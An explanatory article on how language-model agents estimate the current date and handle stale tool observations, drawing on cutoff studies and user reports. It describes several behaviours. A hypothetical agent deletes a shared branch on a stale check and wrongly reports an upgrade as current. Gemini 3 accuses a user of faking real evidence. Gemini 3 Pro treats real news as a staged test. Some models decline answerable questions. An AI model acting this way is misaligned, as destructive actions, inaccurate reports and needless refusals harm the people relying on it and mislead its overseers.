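# How language-model agents keep track of the date and of changes in the systems they act on

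## What does it mean for an agent to be out of date?

A language-model agent is out of date when it acts on information that no longer matches the world. Such an agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, working in a loop in which it calls tools such as a file reader or a command line, takes in the results, and picks its next step. Companies use agents to write software, run servers, answer customers and do research. The model learned from text that ends at a particular date, but the files, software libraries and services the agent acts on keep changing after that date, sometimes while the agent is working. The damage from being out of date can be small, such as code that calls a function its library has since dropped, or permanent, such as the deletion of work that a colleague added ten minutes earlier.

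### What a model knows, and up to when

Developers make a model in two phases. In the first, pre-training, they feed a neural network text from books, websites and code repositories, which amounts to hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens (word-sized pieces of text) according to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026). They adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The network picks up knowledge of the world as a by-product, since to correctly complete a sentence about the president of France it must have learned the president's name. The text was written at different times, so the network learns to predict sentences that were true in 2012 as well as sentences that were true last spring.

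Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The developers continue the next-token training on a much smaller set of example dialogues in which an assistant answers a user well. Then they commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes the model toward answers that a separate scoring model rates highly. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, describes the same two steps for its own models. Shankar (2026) explains in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* that models also learn tool calling and much of their reasoning skill during post-training.

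Most of a model's information about events therefore comes from pre-training, which is expensive and takes months. Developers get several products out of one pre-training run by applying newer post-training to the same saved network. According to Shankar, this is why a newly released model can have no more recent information than its predecessor. Consistent with this, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the end of the training data for three successive releases, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

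A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains nothing. Developers report this date for their own models, but not always. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its 2026 models, lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026. But when Jozefiak collected the cutoff dates of 20 current models in September 2026 for *How Stale Is Your AI?*, developers had published the dates for only 10.

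A single cutoff date is also a simplification. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the page for a model released on September 1, 2026, separates the end of the training data from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Fable 5.1, both fall in June 2026. For the older and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, the training data runs to July 2025 but reliable knowledge only to February 2025. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 and still listed it in September 2026, about a year and a half after its reliable knowledge ended.

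Even when a model's published cutoff is reliable, its knowledge of a given subject may stop well before that date. A model may be current on elections but a year behind on some programming library. Its effective cutoff for a subject is the date up to which its knowledge of that subject is current.

Some lag is unavoidable, because fine-tuning and safety testing take months after the data collection ends. The lag was under three months for Fable 5.1 and, by Jozefiak's dates, about thirteen months for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February 2026 with a cutoff of January 2025. The search company Brave notes in its glossary entry *Knowledge cutoff* that a model without access to newer sources may answer a question about later events confidently and give no sign that the answer is old.

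### The loop, and the text it leaves behind

On its own, a model takes in text, puts out text and stops. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for agent developers, says it has no memory between calls and no loop. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, supplies the memory and the loop. It runs the model's tool calls and controls what text the model sees.

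*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an engineer at OpenAI, describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, handles a request such as adding a diagram to a project's README file. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the working environment and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints the README. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user and the turn ends. The model has no direct access to the disk, and nothing there changes until the harness runs a tool, as lecture slides from UT Austin explain.

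Part of the opening text is the system prompt, which the operator or product places before the conversation. It is the usual place for facts the model could not have learned in training. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the one in the Claude apps as a source of up-to-date information, such as which models and products the company now offers. An earlier version of the page gave the current date as its example. Developers who build on Anthropic's API do not get these prompts and have to supply such facts themselves.

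The system prompt for Claude 4.6 included a sentence stating that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. The programmer Simon Willison explains that without it the model would deny that Trump was president, because of its cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won in 2020. Anthropic removed the sentence for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026. Yet the training data for Claude 4.6 already ran to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. Evidently, including text written after an event in the training data does not guarantee that a model's statements about the event will be correct.

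An observation is what a tool returned at one moment, kept as fixed text in what the model sees. (The word comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent is anything that takes in observations and puts out actions.) As Willison explains for newcomers in *How coding agents work*, the model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to replay the entire conversation each time, including old tool results.

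Harnesses also have a financial reason not to edit those old results. Providers charge less for the start of a prompt if they have recently processed identical text, and an edit near the top removes the discount for everything after it. So Codex keeps each old prompt as an exact prefix of the next one. If the user changes the working directory partway through, Codex adds a message with the new directory and leaves the old message in place.

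The thing an observation describes can still change. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) stress in *When Agent Context Goes Stale* that tool results are snapshots, not live views: a second agent may edit a file that the first has read, a developer may change a setting by hand, or an unrelated program may update the database. When the agent itself rewrites a file, its earlier reading also describes a version that no longer exists. An observation is stale if it is still in the model's context and a fresh reading of the same source would return something different. A fresh reading leaves the old one in the context, so the model has to go by the later one.

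Long tasks complicate this further because the context window, the amount of text a model can process in one call, is limited. When it fills up, the harness compacts the history by replacing it with a summary. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* describes this as losing detail to make room. The lost details can include the command behind a statement and when the agent ran it. For example, the summary may say "The branch is fully merged" without mentioning that this came from a listing at 10:02.

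### One task, three errors

Suppose on December 3, 2026, a small team asks an agent to upgrade its booking website to the current release of the web framework it uses, check that the settings are right, and delete the old branch on the team's shared server. (A branch is a separate line of work in a project's version history.) The model's knowledge cutoff is January 2026, and the prompt doesn't include today's date.

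The settings file has a comment with instructions to use the payment provider's old address until September 1, 2026, and the new one after that. The agent reads the comment correctly, but it assumes the present is early 2026, shortly after its training data ends, so it leaves the old address in place. Payments fail because the agent is wrong about today's date, even though the information in front of it is accurate and complete.

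The agent next upgrades the framework. Version 5 was the newest release when the agent's training data ended, but version 6 came out in June. The agent changes the project's version pin, the line that fixes which release of a library the project installs, from 4 to 5 and reports that the website is up to date. Its knowledge is outdated because version 5 is no longer the newest release in December.

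The agent makes a different kind of mistake with the branch. At 10:02 it lists the commits (saved changes) on the old branch and finds that all of them are also in the main line of work, so deleting the branch would lose nothing. It then spends forty minutes on the upgrade. At 10:25 a colleague who has not heard about the cleanup pushes an urgent fix to the old branch. At 10:45 the agent deletes the branch. Unless the colleague still has a copy on her own machine, the fix may be gone. The agent did check the branch, but it acted on a stale observation, which was true at 10:02 and no longer true when it deleted the branch.

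A clock would have prevented the payment failure. The harness could have put the date in the system prompt, or the agent could have run a command that prints it. The date would not have produced version 6, though. A model that knows it is December can suspect that the framework has moved on since January, but the new version's number and its changed functions are nowhere in its weights. For those it needs current documentation, or the public index where the framework's makers list their releases. And no documentation describes what a colleague did at 10:25 that morning. Only a fresh reading of the branch could have shown the fix, and the right time for it was just before the deletion. (Even then a few seconds remain in which somebody could push another change. To close that gap the deletion itself has to be conditional, so that the server carries it out only if the branch still ends at the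 commit the agent last saw.)

Re-reading doesn't substitute for the other two either. The agent could have opened the settings file and the version pin twenty times without learning that September had passed or that version 6 existed.

The errors do make each other worse. An agent that takes the present to be January 2026 has little reason to look for later releases, so a wrong date can keep it from questioning outdated knowledge. Corrections to the first two errors can also go out of date. A documentation page the agent has fetched is an observation that can go stale like any other. A date can go stale too. If an agent works for three days with the first day's date at the top of its prompt, it is two days behind by the end. This hardly matters for an ordinary coding task, but it might for one that schedules payments or renews certificates.

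### Stale, or never checked

In a variant of the example, the agent never lists the commits. It sees a branch with "old" in its name, assumes that the team merged it long ago, as teams usually do, and deletes it at 10:45. The colleague's fix is lost, as before. Somebody writing up the accident could easily report in both cases that the agent acted on outdated information, but that would be wrong in the second case, because the agent was only guessing that the branch had been merged, and its guess may not have been true at any time that day.

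Under Liu and colleagues' definition, information can be stale only if the agent has read it. This distinction matters in practice because some defenses work against only one of the two failures. Software that warns the agent when the source of an earlier reading changes would have caught the colleague's push in the original story, but it would not help in the altered story, where there was no earlier reading. Requiring the agent to inspect a branch immediately before deleting it works in both cases.

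To tell whether an agent was out of date or wrong from the start, an investigator needs its transcript, the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. The investigator looks for a tool result that reported the state in question, then checks whether it was correct when the tool returned it. If there is no such result, the agent guessed. If the result came from the wrong place, the agent misidentified its target. For instance, it may have read the test server and then deleted something on the live one, and a more recent reading of the test server would not have prevented that mistake.

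The agent's own account is weaker evidence than the tool results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a similar point about testing: an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. "I confirmed that the branch was merged" is likewise a sentence the model generated, and it is evidence of a check only if the transcript also contains the listing. Compaction may remove that listing from the working prompt. A reading from 10:02 and an assumption can then look the same in the summary, to both the model and the investigator, unless the harness has kept the full record elsewhere.

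## Where does a model's sense of the current date come from, and how far behind is it?

A model with no date in its prompt behaves as though it were some particular year. Pre-training teaches it which verb tenses go with which years, and post-training teaches it what to reply when asked the date. In a finished model, the year implied by its tenses and the year it states are both usually within a year of the end of its training data. But *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that the two behaviors rely on different mechanisms inside the network, and that correcting one mostly leaves the other unchanged.

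### The year in the grammar

The Stanford researchers gave models openings such as "In 1960 there", for every year from 1950 to 2050, and recorded the probability of each possible next word. They counted "was" and "were" as past, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. They pooled present and future because English can use the present tense for future events, as when "In 2025 there is" introduces an election that has not happened yet. A model's tense-implied year is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more likely than the past ones.

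They ran the test on 13 base models, which have gone through pre-training but not post-training, and compared the results with the dates the training data ended. The average error was 0.85 years, or about 10 months. Including a month in the opening words reduced this to about nine months. More than half of the remaining error came from one model, OLMo2-7B, which switched tense in January 2029, five years too late.

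Eight of the 13 models switched tense a year or two early, four in the right year and one late. A likely reason is that people keep writing about a year long after it ends. By the end of 2023, the web had four years of writing that looked back on 2019 but hardly any that looked back on 2023, and most mentions of 2023 were in plans and forecasts. The period just before the cutoff therefore looks more like the future in the training data than it should.

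Van Adrichem and colleagues could check where the tense-implied year comes from because the OLMo2 models have public training data. The models are pre-trained first on a large general crawl of the web and then on a smaller, better selection. The tense-implied year of the 1-billion-parameter model was 2021 after the general crawl and 2023 after the selection. When the researchers counted how often "In [year] there" comes before each tense in the training text, they got 2020 and 2024, so the counts predict the model's behavior fairly well.

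Knowledge of events is a much worse guide than grammar. The same researchers asked models for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. Base models gave the answer that was current at the end of their training data only 4% of the time, and a real but older answer 81% of the time.

The team also looked for where in the network the year determines the verb's tense. Each layer of a model represents each token as a long list of numbers. In OLMo2-7B, the researchers searched those numbers for a single direction that separates past years from the rest. They then ran the model on a sentence with one year and replaced its value along that direction with the value from a sentence with another year. If the model uses this direction to choose the tense, replacing the value for 1960 with the value for 2040 should change "was" to "will".

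The swap worked on the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. A randomly chosen direction gave the expected tense in 14% of cases, the share of pairs in which both years take the same tense anyway. An untrained copy of the network had no such direction. The model seems to look up the tense from the year much as it looks up a capital from the name of a country.

### The year a model gives when asked

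The stated year is the one a model gives when asked directly. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is". Before post-training, the answers varied widely. The smaller OLMo2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the model put only about 6% probability on the year it gave.

This changed with supervised fine-tuning, the step in which developers train a model on example dialogues. Both OLMo2 models then gave 2023 on every prompt, with 50 to 60% probability. 2023 was both the year their data ended and the most common year in the example dialogues, so the researchers repeated the fine-tuning on edited dialogues to separate the two effects. When they dropped every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently gave 2021. When they added 200 to every year, it gave 2223. Fine-tuning on dialogues is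 enough to make a model favor one year, but the years in the dialogues determine which one. A developer who reuses last year's dialogues for this year's model may therefore get a model that gives last year as the current year.

The researchers found no fixed part of the network that determined the year the model stated. They switched off small groups of layers, one token at a time, and watched how the answer changed. Different parts mattered for "What is the current year?" and for "Current year:". Often the most influential token was the first one in the prompt, whatever it was.

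### Moving one year without the other

Three methods could in principle bring an old model up to date. An operator can put the year in the system prompt. A developer can fine-tune the model on dialogues that mention later years, or edit its weights directly to rewrite a particular association. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried all three on the 1-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Stated year | Tense-implied year |
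|---|---|---|
| Target year in the system prompt | Exact for 94.6% of 351 targets | Exact for 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on dialogues with shifted years | Within a year of all 8 targets | Exact for 1 of 8 |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | Exact for all 8 | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Weight edit aimed at the tense | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years of all 8 |

The 94.6% figure is for a model that was fine-tuned with a system prompt that gave the year. Without that training, the same model gave the prompted year only about half the time and was off by nearly seven years on average. Models evidently have to learn to use a date in the prompt.

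The 1.7% figure looks worse than it is because the targets ran from 1900 to 2250, a range that includes many years no operator would need. When the target was 2029, six years after the end of the data, the prompt moved the tense-implied year to exactly 2029, but when the target was 2041, it moved the year only to 2024. Operators usually need a shift of a year or two, and the averages are little evidence of how well the prompt works for shifts that small.

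Larger models are not reliably better. With prompting, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B stated the right year every time, but its use of tense implied the right year 1.1% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter version's use of tense implied the right year 53.3% of the time, the best of any model in the study. Google's Gemma 3 stated the right year less often at 27 billion parameters (30%) than at 12 billion (99%).

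So a model that correctly reports the date from its system prompt may still write about the past year as if it were in the future. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested which verb a model picks after three words, but not whether this affects what an agent does. Models also sometimes reject the date they are given. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 rejected what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told it about the year.

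### Why knowledge thins out before the cutoff

A model's reported cutoff is not a firm starting point for guessing the date, because the model's knowledge is usually incomplete up to that cutoff. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff and a way to measure it without seeing the training data. They collected a version of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, then measured each model's perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a text, on every version. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, because the model's training fits that month's version best.

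For RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, the best fit was mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two reasons for the gap.

One reason a model's sense of the date lags is that new web crawls contain many old pages. Most of these models learned largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A 2023 crawl collects whatever is online in 2023, including Wikipedia articles that someone copied to another site in 2017 and never updated. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data was from before 2023. Falcon's developers excluded wikipedia.org, but a version of the model trained only on the remaining web pages still matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020.

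The other is deduplication, the filtering meant to remove repeated text. It missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbering, so an old version of an article could appear many times while the newest appeared once. Deduplication can also hurt when it works properly. The Pile, an older dataset, deliberately included Wikipedia's March 2020 edition three times, and models trained on it fit March 2020 almost exactly. Removing the extra copies in a deduplicated version of the Pile moved the effective cutoff back.

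Van Adrichem and colleagues ran the same measurement on five later models with data up to December 2023, and the best fit was still somewhere between 2018 and 2020, though developers may filter better now than they did for the older models in the earlier study. Outsiders can only guess at the cause in closed models. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), from Ai2, the institute that makes OLMo, quotes Marone as saying that the team also analyzed some closed models but could not verify what it found.

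Van Adrichem and colleagues present their tense test as an improvement on this method, since perplexity missed the end of the data by an average of 2.71 years and tense missed it by 0.85 years. The comparison is a bit unfair to Cheng and colleagues, who were not trying to find the end of the data. Three dates for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B can all be right because they measure different things: its data runs to December 2023, it switches tense at 2022, and it best fits the May 2019 version of Wikipedia.

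Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested models more directly by asking them about the news. From some 80,000 news items they selected 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025 whose answers nobody could have known in advance, such as the date of an actor's death. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and the researchers used a statistical procedure to find dates at which the scores dropped. Many models had more than one drop. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The researchers also asked each model for its own cutoff.

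| Model | Cutoff per developer | Cutoff per model | Drops in measured knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
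| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier drops mark separate phases of training, for instance a main run that ended in early 2023 and a later one with less data. But at least a dozen of the models they tested, from nine companies, have a drop in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have finished a training phase in the same month. More probably, the benchmark's questions get harder around that time, or the companies all used web data that has less material from then on.

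Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret, because a model gets no credit for declining a question it could have answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions from before February 2023 and 47% of those from the period after, so some of the drop in its score could be due to caution. The final drop is much more convincing evidence of a training cutoff, because it falls within a month of the one Anthropic reports.

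### What a model knows and what it says it knows

An obvious way to find out where a model's knowledge ends is to ask it. Investors have a strong interest in whether this works, because they backtest forecasting models by having them predict past prices and comparing the predictions with what happened. A backtest is useless if the model's training data already included those prices.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, built a benchmark for this from 2,226 dated facts about the US economy between 1999 and 2026: inflation and other monthly figures, share prices, and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. They asked for each value in a plain multiple-choice question. In a separate question, they offered every value twice, once with the claim "I know this value" and once as a guess. For the accuracy figures, they excluded numbers that a model could get right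 by repeating last month's, which left chance accuracy at about 27%.

GPT-5 got 76% of the facts right but claimed to know only 38%. It got 61% of the facts it denied knowing right. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly guessed $55.51. An investor who tested GPT-5 only on facts it denied knowing would therefore still be testing it largely on answers it had seen. Such a denial isn't necessarily false, since a person who is 60% sure of an answer might also say they don't know it.

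The older GPT-4o also answered more questions correctly (50%) than it reported being able to answer (20%). Llama 3.3 70B did the opposite. Its accuracy fell to chance on facts from after the middle of 2021, but it still reported being able to answer questions about facts up to early 2023, seven quarters later. The effective cutoff also depends on the subject. On Pęzik and colleagues' news questions, the same model stayed accurate until 2023, and Meta reports a cutoff of December 2023. Exact financial figures are presumably rarer in the training text than news stories, and a number must appear there several times for a model to retain it.

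Qian and colleagues then told the models to assume that it was the last day of the month before each event. With this instruction, GPT-5's claims of already knowing the outcome fell from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. As with the system prompt and the tense-implied year, a date in the prompt changed what the model said about itself and left what it had learned alone. (Models trained only on text from before a given date would avoid the problem, but the ones Qian and colleagues tried were too small to do better than chance.)

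GPT-5's claims and its knowledge both end in the third quarter of 2024, which matches its reported cutoff of September 2024. So some models give their own cutoff fairly accurately while others are years off, and a user can't tell which from the answer.

### Guessing the date without a clock

An agent that can look up the current date should do so. But what date should the model assume when the operator has left it out of the prompt and the agent has no tool that returns it?

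Its cutoff is the one date it can be sure has passed, which makes it the worst reasonable guess. Apart from testers, nobody uses a model until its release, months after the cutoff, and then people use it until the developer withdraws it. If they use it about equally throughout, the best single guess is the middle of that period:

best guess = cutoff + delay to release + half the service life

Developers publish the dates needed to estimate this lag. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of June 9, 2026, a delay of about five months. A model that Anthropic has already withdrawn is a better guide to service life. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a version date of September 29, 2025, as due to retire on November 30, 2026, after 14 months. If Claude Fable 5 stays in service as long, the midpoint of its service will fall about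 12 months after its cutoff. With no other information, it should therefore estimate the date as January 2027, give or take seven months.

The delay between a model's cutoff and its release varies, and so does its service life. Four other Claude models that Anthropic has retired lasted about 12, 13, 16 and 25 months, counting from the dates in their version names. Google promises in *model versions* to keep Gemini 2.5 Pro for at least 16 months. For a model with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 13-month delay and a 16-month service life, the guess would be 21 months after the cutoff, which is the delay plus half the service life.

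A model's estimate of the current date should be slightly later still if its time in service is unknown. Long-lived models answer questions over more months, so a model answering a question is more likely to be long-lived than a simple average suggests. The five Claude lifetimes above average 16 months, and half of that is 8. If each model is weighted by its months in service, the expected age at the moment of a question is the average squared lifetime divided by twice the average lifetime, or 278 / 32, which is 8.7 months. The correction is small here but would be large for models with public weights, which people can run for as long as they like. Heavy use in the first weeks after a release lowers the expected age.

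The cutoff itself needs a bigger correction. Unless the developer has told the model its cutoff, the model has to estimate it, and the estimate is usually too early. In Pęzik and colleagues' comparison, developers had published cutoffs for 23 of the models. When asked, 17 of the 23 gave an earlier date than the developer, six gave the same date and none gave a later one. The median shortfall was nine months.

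Having little training data about the last months before the cutoff would produce this bias, and so would training on old example dialogues. Old chatbot transcripts on the web probably add to it. GPT-OSS-120B gives its cutoff as September 2021, which is nearly three years too early but is the correct cutoff for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model whose answers people posted widely online.

Since the bias has a known direction, a model can correct for it by moving its guess later. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 put its own cutoff at April 2024. Adding 12 months would give a current date of April 2025, which is too early because Anthropic released the model a month later. Adding another nine months, the typical shortfall, gives January 2026. This is close to December 2025, the middle of the period when Anthropic offered the model (May 2025 to June 2026). Claude Sonnet 4's own shortfall is exactly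 nine months, so the correction will be less accurate for other models. A model that has its true cutoff from the developer should skip this correction, or it will count the same delay twice.

Anything with a date in the agent's context narrows the range further. Suppose Claude Fable 5 estimates that the current date is between June 2026 and August 2027, then finds a commit from April 2027 in the project. The range shrinks to April to August 2027, and its midpoint is June 2027.

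All this is only useful if the model names a year, and fine-tuning tends to teach caution instead. The fine-tuned OLMo2 models declined to answer 54% of van Adrichem and colleagues' questions on topics such as the most recent Olympics and Nobel laureates. "I can't know the current date" is true, but it doesn't help a user who wanted a year. An agent also has to use some year when it fills in a copyright notice or decides whether a certificate has expired, and if it hasn't worked one out, it will probably use one from its training. If the agent writes that it is assuming 2027 because it has no clock, the user can easily see the assumption and correct it.

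The guess will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, with a cutoff of June 2026, so the rule gives June 2027. If the model stays in service for 14 months, "2027" will be wrong for the first four months but right for the other ten, when "2026", the year of its cutoff, would be wrong.

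## What does a model do when the date or the news contradicts its training?

A model usually uses the date in its prompt. When it doesn't, the errors range from putting last year's date in a copyright notice to arguing at length that real news articles are forgeries. The documented cases are anecdotes, mostly from users of Google's Gemini models and of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In some, the model had the right date but still wrote as if it were an earlier year. In others, it detected a conflict between the date and its training and rejected the date as false.

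### The date line and what stands beside it

Products normally supply the date in a line of the system prompt, which the software fills in when a conversation starts. Anthropic's October 2025 prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the date in its second sentence, right after introducing Claude. By September 2026 the company had moved it. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 contains the date only once, a few lines from the end, and that this suits caching because a new date there leaves almost all of the cached, discounted text unchanged.

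The November 9, 2026 version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the end of May 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. Under this prompt, the model should answer as "a highly informed individual in May 2026" would when talking to someone from the current date. If a user asks who holds some office, the model should name the last holder it knows of, add that this may be outdated and suggest a web search. It should neither confirm nor deny claims it can't check about later events. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 has the same rules, with June in place of May.

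The Opus 5 prompt also covers news from after the end of the model's training data. On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both to comply with US export controls. It restored access on July 1. The prompt describes these events and instructs the model not to deny that the suspension happened. An older prompt included the sentence about Donald Trump's presidency for the same reason, as reported in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026). Such additions cover only the events that someone at the company thought to include.

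Published prompts don't reliably show what agents receive. Anthropic publishes one prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. According to Willison, the company doesn't publish the prompts for its agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Coding agents commonly get the date in a short block about the working environment, along with the operating system and the project folder.

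### When the date line fails

A date that was right at the start of a session can be wrong by the end. In June 2026, a Cursor user had an agent process files from folders named by date, in a chat that lasted more than one day. When the user asked in Japanese for today's batch, the agent processed the June 22 folder until the user told it the date was June 23. An explanation in the forum thread *Agent interprets「今日」from chat summary instead of current session date* (2026) gives two causes. Cursor supplied the date when the chat began and never updated it, and the running summary of a long chat can keep pointing to the previous day's folder.

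Resumed sessions have the same problem. *Compare Versions*, a copy of the release notes for Claude Code, lists a fix for background sessions that did not give the model the correct date after the computer woke from sleep.

Updating the date at the top of the prompt at midnight loses the cache discount on a session that may by then be very long. At least one coding tool instead attaches the date to the newest user message, much as Codex adds a message when the working directory changes. Some users run a small script that timestamps every message, which also gives the model a way to tell how much time has passed between messages, such as a gap of five hours.

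Sometimes the model changes a date that the product probably supplied correctly. *Today is the Wrong Year* (2026) collects complaints from February 2026 that Cursor's agent was a year behind. When a user asked for the date without an internet search, the agent answered "Monday, February 9, 2025". Another user found 2025 in a license file the agent had just written. Cursor's staff first replied that the product was sending the model the wrong year. After trying a fix, they wrote that the error was "quite baked into the model itself" and that changes to the system prompt had had mixed results.

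The weekday supports the second explanation. February 9 was a Monday in 2026 but a Sunday in 2025. Later posts in the thread mention Thursday, February 19, 2025 and Saturday, February 21, 2025, and those weekdays are also right only for 2026. Software that calculated the weekday from a 2025 date would have given the 2025 weekday. More likely, the prompt contained the correct date, and the model copied everything but the year, which it replaced with one it had seen more often in training. If so, asking a model what date its prompt contains is a bad way to find out, and the staff may have blamed the product at first because they relied on the model's answer.

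### Old years in search queries

Agents that write their own web search queries often add a year, which can be out of date. In May 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in Cursor searched for "supabase cli macos homebrew 2024" while working on a task about installing a current tool. In *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* (2025), the user reports that the model added 2024 to nearly every search and that reminding it of the date seemed to help. In *Can we make the agent aware of the current date?* (2025), another Cursor user reports that the agent searched for the editor's "best practices 2024" in 2025.

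*Cursor not aware about the date when thinking* reports that Cursor's own model, Composer 1.5, also put 2024 into a query for a piece of monitoring software. Yet when users asked for the date in February 2026, it was one of the models that answered 2025. The two years come from different people's sessions, so they are weak evidence by themselves, but they fit van Adrichem and colleagues' finding that a model has no single current year that all its behavior draws on.

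The habit probably comes from the web itself, where many pages have titles such as "Best laptops 2024". It does harm because a search engine favors pages that match the query, so the agent gets a page of results from 2024 and has even less reason to suspect that the year is later. Some search tools also accept a start date and an end date. A wrong end date is worse than a wrong word in the query, because the tool then leaves out every newer page. In February 2026 the developers of one application noticed models filling in these fields with dates from their training, although the prompt included today's date. They added the date a second time in the format the search tool expects, and told the model to use it as the end of any range unless the user wanted something else. (Old years do belong in some queries. A search for the 2024 election results should contain 2024.)

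An agent using the wrong year can also corrupt correct data. In *Make Composer aware of today's date*, a user complained that the model sometimes tried to "fix" dates because it misread them as future dates.

### Gemini and the year 2025

Gemini 2.5 did something similar in April 2025. While helping a user debug a script, it wrote in its reasoning that the dates in the output were far in the future and blamed a faulty clock on the user's machine. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* reports that when the user asked what day it thought it was, the model apologized and withdrew the remark about the clock, but still described April 3, 2025 as about a year away.

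The best-known case came that November, when Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reprints Karpathy's account. The model denied that it was 2025 and kept giving reasons why Karpathy must be tricking it. When he showed it articles and images from 2025, it replied that they were fake, accused him of making them with generative AI, and listed the "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries. It did the same with the thumbnails in a page of Google Image results.

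Karpathy then noticed that the Google Search tool was off. With it on, the model searched and accepted that it was 2025. *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a TechCrunch story reprinted by BusinessGhana, quotes the model's reply, which included the phrase "a massive case of temporal shock". Karpathy also suspected that the early version had an out-of-date system prompt, so the model may have been given the wrong date, and at first it had no way to check.

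The model was right to give the search results more weight than the screenshots. Karpathy could have faked the screenshots, since by 2025 anybody could generate a convincing article or photograph, but he did not control the search results. The model's error was its initial assumption about the date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that Gemini 3's training data ran through 2024. Nobody can use a model before its training data ends, so such a model should already expect a date like November 2025.

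Gemini 3 Pro also didn't say "I can't tell", an answer it generally avoided. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reports that on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the model gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it did not get right and declined the rest. For GPT-5.1, the figure was 51%. This tendency may partly explain why Gemini 3 Pro kept inventing explanations.

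A model with a search tool and the correct date can still doubt current news. In February 2026, a person who used Gemini 3 Pro at work read the reasoning it produced before its answers. When asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning treated the news pages it had found as suspect and possibly satire because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. When asked about the best language models, it took GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 for speculation about future products. After a question about the vice president hosting *The Charlie Kirk Show*, it concluded that the search results were simulated and that someone was testing how it handled invented scenarios. It counted the date in its prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence of this.

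If a model treats its situation as likely to be made up, adding more text is unlikely to change that, because a made-up scenario would also contain a date line and matching news stories. Each new source that agrees with the others makes the scenario look more thorough.

The model's answers were nearly always reasonable, though it took a lot of time and text to reach them. A model that plays along with a scenario in which Hegseth leads the department gives the same answer as a model that accepts this as fact, so scoring only the answers doesn't reveal the difference. The difference shows when the task is less clear-cut. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model considered that the user might want a forecast presented as news.

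### How far the anecdotes reach

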